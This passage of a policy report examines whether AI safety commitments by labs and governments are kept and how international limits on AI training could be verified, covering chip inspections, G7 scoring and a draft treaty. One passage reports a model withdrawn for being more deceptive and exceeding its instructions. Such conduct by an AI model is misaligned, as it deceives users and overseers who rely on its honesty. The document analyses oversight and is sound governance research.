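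A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it before it falls due. In March 2025, Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to define the tests for its next danger level before developing models at the current level. Anyone who scored the company against the revised commitments would not count this as a broken promise.

### Whether the frameworks have held anything back

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best public evidence that a framework can affect a company's work. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "critical" threshold needs safeguards even during development. For cyberattacks, critical means roughly that a model can break into well-protected systems with little or no human help. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. It paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Help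 Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It acted on a preliminary assessment, before it was required to.

That same month, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new rules could be stricter, since the company was tightening its safeguards at the time. But the framework lets OpenAI's leaders reject the advice of its internal safety group, so they had considerable freedom either way.

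A few weeks later OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The decision was costly, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI was complying with the framework. The framework's three main categories are biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, none of which covers deceiving a customer. Sam Altman also said that the model would not have been good for users, which is a reason to hold back any product.

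### How the G7 scores itself against its promises

The longest record of government compliance comes from the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that is independent of the G7. After each summit, it picks about 20 of the leaders' commitments. For each commitment, its analysts give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or −1 for failure, then convert the average into a percentage. A government that started work on every commitment but finished none would score 50%.

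The group's average compliance figures for digital policy include AI commitments. *G7 France*, a volume for the 2026 summit in Évian, puts average compliance at 74% across 22 digital commitments, compared with 78% for all subjects. Compliance was 97% for the 2023 summit and 94% for 2024. Compliance with the six digital commitments from 2025 that the analysts assessed had reached 83% by that December. Britain led with 90%, followed by the EU with 88% and Canada with 86%. The United States, France and Germany tied behind them.

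The 74% figure is hard to reconcile with the yearly ones, because the lowest was 72% and several were far higher. Small differences between members therefore deserve little weight.

A larger problem is that the G7's good scores are not evidence that it has made advanced AI safer. The shares Scott gives in *G7 France* imply about 28 AI commitments in 2024 and 47 in 2025, and the analysts score only a few of them. The one listed in the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025) concerns AI at work, and the one in the *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) is a promise to keep exploring ways to understand AI and share research. A government can keep both commitments without testing any frontier models.

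### What treaties achieve

Compliance scores can be high even if the promises changed nothing, as Downs and colleagues argued. Treaty researchers address this by studying what happened to the problem the treaty was supposed to solve. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues combined the results of many such studies in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They searched some 24,000 records, found 224 relevant studies and could pool the results of 82, covering 53 treaties, as one of the researchers told Nautilus.

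Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The researchers found no measurable overall benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping or security. They also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty.

| Feature | Linked to better results outside trade and finance? |
|---|---|
| Enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion | Yes |
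| Oversight | No |
| Procedures for complaints | No |
| Transparency | No |

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, also reports two findings relevant to informal groups. Treaties from larger negotiations tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because the parties had to satisfy more objectors, as Underdal's law predicts. Effects were also larger around the time of signing than after the treaty came into force. If much of a treaty's effect comes from promising publicly, a group may lose less by lacking legal powers than lawyers would expect.

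These results are discouraging for AI commitments, which mostly concern security and have little enforcement. They also seem to conflict with advice from Wang and colleagues that companies publish evidence of what they have done. Such evidence would make compliance easier to measure, but the treaty research gives little reason to think that publication alone would improve compliance.

The meta-analysis could overstate the effect of enforcement, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. It also had to put very different outcomes, such as child labour and pollution, on a single statistical scale. Some treaties had few good studies, and failing to detect an effect doesn't prove there was none. None of the treaties dealt with private companies in a technological race.

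### Problems with measuring compliance

A more basic problem with the company scores is that Wang and colleagues measured what companies published rather than what they did. Suppose two companies each keep 20 of the 30 parts of the pledges. If one publishes evidence for all 20 and the other for only 10, they score 67% and 33%, even though they kept the same number. This matters most for protecting model weights, since a careful company may not want to describe its defences to thieves. Scores can also be too high. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

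Vague promises are also hard to score. A company can satisfy "advancing privacy" with almost any privacy project, and even careful readers may disagree about what counts. The scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, which is only about halfway between the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers and perfect agreement. They resolved their disagreements by discussion, but another team might have reached different scores.

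Companies may also sign because they already do what the text requires. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the earlier group's business better. They also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. The two comparisons largely overlap, because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. One company is weak evidence, but signing early doesn't seem to explain the higher scores.

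A company that appears to be keeping a voluntary commitment may instead be complying with a law. California passed the Transparency in Frontier AI Act in September 2025, and the EU has a code of practice for the most capable models under its AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices match both. Anthropic likewise keeps separate documents for its legal duties. The Future of Life Institute found that five American companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Those deadlines may have prompted the improvements more than the commitments the companies signed in Seoul did.

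Some findings hold up despite these problems. Eleven companies had published frameworks by early 2025, before California's law existed, and eight of those had no framework when they signed in Seoul. The EU had already passed its law, which may have encouraged some of the frameworks but doesn't easily explain why so many appeared just before the Paris summit. Several signatories certainly missed the deadline, and leading companies certainly weakened their promises to pause later on. The wide gap between the best and worst White House scores probably reflects a real difference in openness, but the existing scores can't show how much safer any of these promises made a company's conduct.

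### Whether dominant members comply more

No published study has tested whether the dominant member of an informal AI group keeps its promises more or less often than the other members, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

Leading labs have the best scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google came top for both the White House pledges and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. A lab at the frontier has more tests to report, more staff to write them up and more critics watching it, and it may have helped draft the promises. Wealth alone doesn't explain the scores, because Apple was far richer than Anthropic and finished last. However, the leading labs are also among those that have retreated from promises to pause, though many smaller developers never made such a promise.

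The United States scored below Britain, the EU and Canada for compliance with the G7's digital commitments, but the data are too rough to support firm conclusions. In the 2023 pledges, the White House was the dominant party but promised almost nothing itself, so researchers could score only the companies' conduct.

An average score could also hide the pattern Stone described, in which a powerful member overrides the rules only when it has a great deal at stake. A member that kept nineteen easy promises and broke the twentieth, the only one that mattered, would score 95%.

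### A comparison that would settle it

The best test of a promise's effect would compare companies that signed it with similar companies that didn't, before and after the signing. In an invented example, outside experts test the signatories' models for an average of 10 days before the promise and 18 days afterwards, while testing at the other companies rises from 4 days to 9. Of the signatories' 8 extra days, 5 probably came from something that affected everyone, such as a new law, and the promise would account for about 3.

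The White House accord offers a small chance to do this, because Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Researchers could record what outside auditing each of the eight companies had in September 2026 and compare it with what each has after the accord's first deadlines. They would need the contracts and the auditors' working records, not just announcements, and should decide beforehand what counts as an audit. Eight companies are too few for a precise answer, and Microsoft and Amazon may differ from the others in ways that also affect auditing. But if they hired auditors at the same rate as the six signatories, that would suggest the accord had little effect.

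To learn how dominance affects whether members keep their promises, researchers would have to follow the same promise across stronger and weaker members and record what each gave up to keep it. The most useful cases would be promises that require a large sacrifice, such as a test that delays a profitable model by two months. If leading companies kept those promises less often than weaker companies facing similar sacrifices, their dominance would be a likely reason. If they kept them more often, researchers would still need to check whether the leading companies had written the promises to fit their existing plans.

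## Whether anyone can check that the commitments are kept

Most scores for past commitments depend on what companies chose to publish. There are better ways to check, and they differ mainly in how much the checker has to trust the party being checked. The table lists them from most trust required to least.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses | Who must consent | Do AI groups use it? |
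|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | What a member says it does | False or missing statements | The member | Yes, for example the G7's Hiroshima Process |
| Outside audit | Whether a member's records match its claims | Anything outside the auditor's remit | The company, which usually also pays | Barely: the White House accord's external auditors are due by 31 December |
| Joint testing | How one model behaves in particular tests | Models that nobody submits | The developer, unless anyone can download the model | Yes, the network of institutes, but to improve methods |
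| Inspecting data centres and tracking chips | Where chips are and, after more research, what they are doing | Hidden chips | The host government and usually the owner | None has announced it |
| National intelligence | Large sites, purchases and sometimes secret plans | Small sites and most details of what chips compute | Nobody | Governments probably do it alone; no group has announced a shared system |

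### What the Hiroshima reports contain

The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the Hiroshima code of conduct, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire. Its 39 questions, in seven sections, cover subjects such as how an organisation identifies risks, secures its systems and labels AI-generated content. The first organisations to file included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the OECD (2025). Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, counted only 24 reports by late November 2025, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. The OECD now lists 25 reports for the first round on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the questionnaire filled it in.

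Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers "high-level and difficult to verify". The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some described a whole company and others mixed company policy with details of particular models, which made them hard to compare. A third of the reports relied heavily on links, often to web pages that a company can change later. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. They described attacking their own models to find flaws, but rarely gave an error rate or a test score.

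Part of the problem was that many questions asked only whether an organisation did something. A company that tests each model for a month and one that tests each for an afternoon could both truthfully answer yes. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that companies under heavy public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, although they had the staff to give more.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to attest that their reports are accurate. The OECD secretariat checks that each organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but it does not assess the substance of the answers. It may remove an organisation whose conduct contradicts its report, but somebody else would probably have to discover the contradiction.

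According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking of the reports because it could penalise honesty. The concern is reasonable, since a company that admits to weak testing would rank below one that exaggerates if nobody verifies the answers. But without any comparison, a company gets little credit for being careful.

The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May, and more than 50 organisations promised to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list at the launch, though they may have filed since. More reports will help readers see what is normal in the industry, but not whether any one report is true. To help readers check that, Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of a report were independently audited,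 who audited them, when, and what they found.

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up would also depend on self-reporting, since each government would decide what to tell the other.

### What auditors and testers can see

An auditor can check a company's claims against its contracts, its logs and what its staff say. If a company says that it tests every model for dangerous knowledge of biology, the auditor can ask for the results and look for models that have no test results. But the company has to let the auditor in and can limit what the auditor examines.

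Testers need less trust because they see how a model behaves. But they still have to know they have the right model, since a company could submit a safer version than the one it uses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a possible solution, a sealed area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps each side's secrets from the other. It could confirm that the tested model is identical to the one customers use. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced government. They also warn that nobody yet has good tests for many of the properties that matter most.

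Testers also depend on the supplier choosing to give them access. According to the blog post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. If that is right, every other government had to rely on American or British testers, or on Anthropic.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

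Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring radiation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent, because no measurement can convince every expert in advance that a model will cause harm.

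Inspectors can measure the computing used to train a model more easily than the danger the model poses. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. A group could therefore limit the number of operations anyone uses to train a model, and verify the limit by checking the chips.

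According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm both that the owner has described the declared uses of chips accurately and that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

The owner of a known data centre would log every job. Inspectors would choose some jobs and rerun parts of them in a data centre that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. Power meters could show whether the chips had done more work than the log recorded. The inspectors would then work out how many chip-hours were unaccounted for and whether those were enough for a forbidden training run.

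Inspectors would have to be very thorough to confirm that a limit on training runs was being kept. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By its figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to do that many, which is roughly 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a month. If the chips worked together equally efficiently, the banned run would take 28 hours and use only 3.9% of the month's total, so inspectors who had accounted for 95% of the chip-hours could not rule it out. If the owner could spread the run over ten such data centres, they would have to account for more than 99.6%.

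A simpler method is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little space, but it could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to visit the chips but not to see anyone's code.

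The technical reviews of 2024 and 2025 differ in what they cover, but together they give a rough timetable.

| Method | State of readiness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Ready, if owners let them in | None |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Nearly ready, but nobody knows how well they would work | Little preparation |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing technology | No firm estimate |
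| Secure processors added to existing chips | Needs design and testing | Under two years for one version, then installation |
| Taps on the network and power sensors | Needs research and trusted equipment | No firm estimate |
| Tamper-resistant checks built into new chips | Weak versions exist | Two to five years for strong versions |
| Full verification of rules on data-centre computing | Not possible yet | Within five years of serious effort |

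The last estimate, from Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies will be able to train large models across many small data centres. But all these dates depend on somebody paying for the work, and a government that starts in 2027 can't expect to finish on a schedule that researchers drew up in 2025. Baker and colleagues add that people will probably be able to cheat the devices in and around chips until other teams have tried hard to break them.

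Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons, which they expect to remain hard even after five years of effort. If they are right, the promise Bessent described, to involve humans in military decisions, would be among the hardest to check.

Verifying that a limit was kept also doesn't show that it was the right limit. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could prove a company had stayed below a certain number of operations without knowing whether the resulting model was safe.

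### What governments can find out by themselves

Governments can look for hidden data centres without anyone's permission, using satellites, sales records, intercepted messages and informants. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

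Finding a data center is much easier than learning what its chips are doing. Harack and colleagues therefore think that intelligence alone is of limited use for checking compliance with rules on computing, and that the other side has to cooperate. Intelligence is also hard to share. A government that caught a rival cheating through an informant might keep quiet to protect the informant. If it did speak up, other members would have to take its word, which they may reasonably hesitate to do if the accuser is the dominant member.

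### Why a dominant member is harder to deter

Suppose that cheating on a commitment gains a member 20, and being caught costs it 100. Cheating pays on average if

20 − (chance of being caught × 100) > 0,

so the other members need to catch a cheat more than 20% of the time to deter it.

| Who cheats | Chance of being caught | Average result of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| A follower, watched by the leader | 70% | 20 − 70 = −50 |
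| The leader, watched by followers | 10% | 20 − 10 = +10 |

Only the follower keeps its promise, although both face the same rule and penalty. The numbers are invented, but such a gap is plausible. The United States has far more satellites and intelligence staff than most of its partners. Many of those partners' companies also run their software on American servers, while few American laboratories depend on foreign ones.

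The penalty is also unlikely to be equal, because followers that need the leader's chips will hesitate to punish it. If they could make the leader lose only 40, they would have to catch it more than half the time to deter it. If they could make it lose only 15, even catching it every time would not be enough.

Followers who can't check the leader's conduct have less reason to restrain themselves or to share the burden of a safeguard. A leader that wants a demanding agreement may therefore have to accept more inspection than the followers could force on it.

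### Ways to make checking more equal

Followers could share inspectors. If three of them each had an independent 10% chance of catching the leader, at least one would succeed 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), which is enough to deter it in the first example. But their chances would not be independent if all three studied the same satellite pictures. They would do better to divide the work, so that one tracked chip sales, for instance, and another interviewed former employees. Baker and colleagues similarly argue for combining several methods, so that a cheat would have to evade all of them.

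A neutral body could do the checking instead. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would monitor national rules and later try out audits of data centres. Only countries whose rules it had certified could import the most advanced chips. This would put strong pressure on most countries, but less on the one whose companies design the chips. The nuclear precedent has the same weakness, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five it allows to keep theirs.

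Under reciprocal access, each side opens its sites to the other, but equal numbers of visits would favour the larger party. If the leader has 200 data centres and a follower has 20, ten visits to each would cover 5% of the leader's sites and half of the follower's. Visits in proportion to computing power would be fairer. The leader would probably object that it has more secrets to lose, which is one reason researchers want devices that can confirm compliance without revealing a model or its data.

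### A draft agreement with two leaders

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like current methods. Their 2025 draft agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It is a full treaty text and goes far beyond anything an informal group has attempted, but it is useful here because it sets out in detail who may check whom.

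The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. The first limit was low even in 2025. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI used about 20 times that much computation to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Developers would have to report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and use only approved techniques. Runs below 10²² would face no controls.

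The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored site. Governments would have 120 days to register these chips and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. The draft also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, and it protects whistleblowers, including by offering them asylum.

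An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. The council would appoint a director-general to lead a technical body that would do the daily work. In an emergency, the director-general could tighten some limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

| Subject | United States and China | Other members |
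|---|---|---|
| Policy, budget and amendments | Decide by consensus | May suggest amendments and attend reviews every three years |
| Decisions of the technical body | Each has a veto | No veto |
| Training runs between the two limits | Each has an inspector on site who can refuse approval | Need approval from both inspectors |
| Information the technical body holds | Each receives all of it | No equivalent right |
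| Independent verification | Each runs its own programme | May use their own intelligence |
| Inspections of suspected sites | May request one; both must agree | May request one |
| Chips | May own and make them under monitoring | The same |

In return for accepting so little control, the other members would get protection from a danger they could not prevent alone and would keep their access to chips, which the draft would normally deny to outsiders. The council could also admit more members or invite some to its discussions. Scher and colleagues defend the structure by saying that it reflects actual power and that a small council can act faster.

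Having two leaders partly solves the detection problem. The United States and China both have large intelligence services and strong reasons to watch each other, so the chance of either being caught would be higher than the 10% in the example. Other countries would benefit from this rivalry as long as it lasted. But if both leaders wanted to raise the limits, nobody else could stop them.

A government would have to open a suspected site to inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, but the council decides by consensus, so either leader could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. The draft also allows at most 20 of these inspections a year in any one country, which would cover a much smaller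 share of American data centres than of Kenyan ones. The leaders' separate verification programmes would partly make up for these limits, but intelligence agencies can't demand entry to a building.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and suggest starting with hotlines, declarations and notice of large training runs.

One objection is that countries outside the agreement would race ahead. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud services could detect and deter such a country. This is fairly convincing while frontier training needs so many chips, but it would become less so if researchers found much more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model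 that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² a little over four years from now, and anyone could train it without reporting it.

That is why they want to restrict research. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a few people can develop a new algorithm with ordinary computers. The draft relies on interviews, monitoring of researchers' employment, and informants. Many researchers would consider this an intolerable restriction on science, and a government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk of authoritarian abuse but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

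Enforcement is another serious difficulty. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage or even bomb a project that they believed was building superintelligence. The council would review such an attack afterwards, but it needs consensus, so it would be very unlikely to condemn an attack by either founding member. Other countries would have to trust those two members not to use a false alarm as a pretext for attack. They could not easily leave, because a departing country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and would remain open to attack.

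### What a group would have to show

A group that wants others to regard its promises as verified has to start with promises specific enough that others can tell when a member breaks them, such as the White House accord's deadline for hiring auditors. Nobody can verify that a company has "robust" controls until the group says what would count as weak ones.

The group would also need a list of everything the promise covers, such as models, data centres or chips, and someone other than the owners would have to check it for omissions. The group's checkers would need a standing right of entry, because a member that can refuse individual visits will refuse the ones likely to expose a violation. They should be able to report their findings to all the members, including violations and inconclusive results. All of this would have to apply to the dominant member as well.

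Finally, the group should measure how often its inspectors catch violations. Baker and colleagues recommend hiring teams to try to defeat verification systems before governments rely on them. If such a team hid 20 mock violations in members' data centres, such as an unlogged training run or a rack of unregistered chips, and the inspectors found 14, the group would have a rough estimate of its detection rate, 70%, to weigh against what a member could gain by cheating. It should calculate the rate separately for the dominant member's sites, since the average over all members could be high even if the inspectors found almost none of the violations there.
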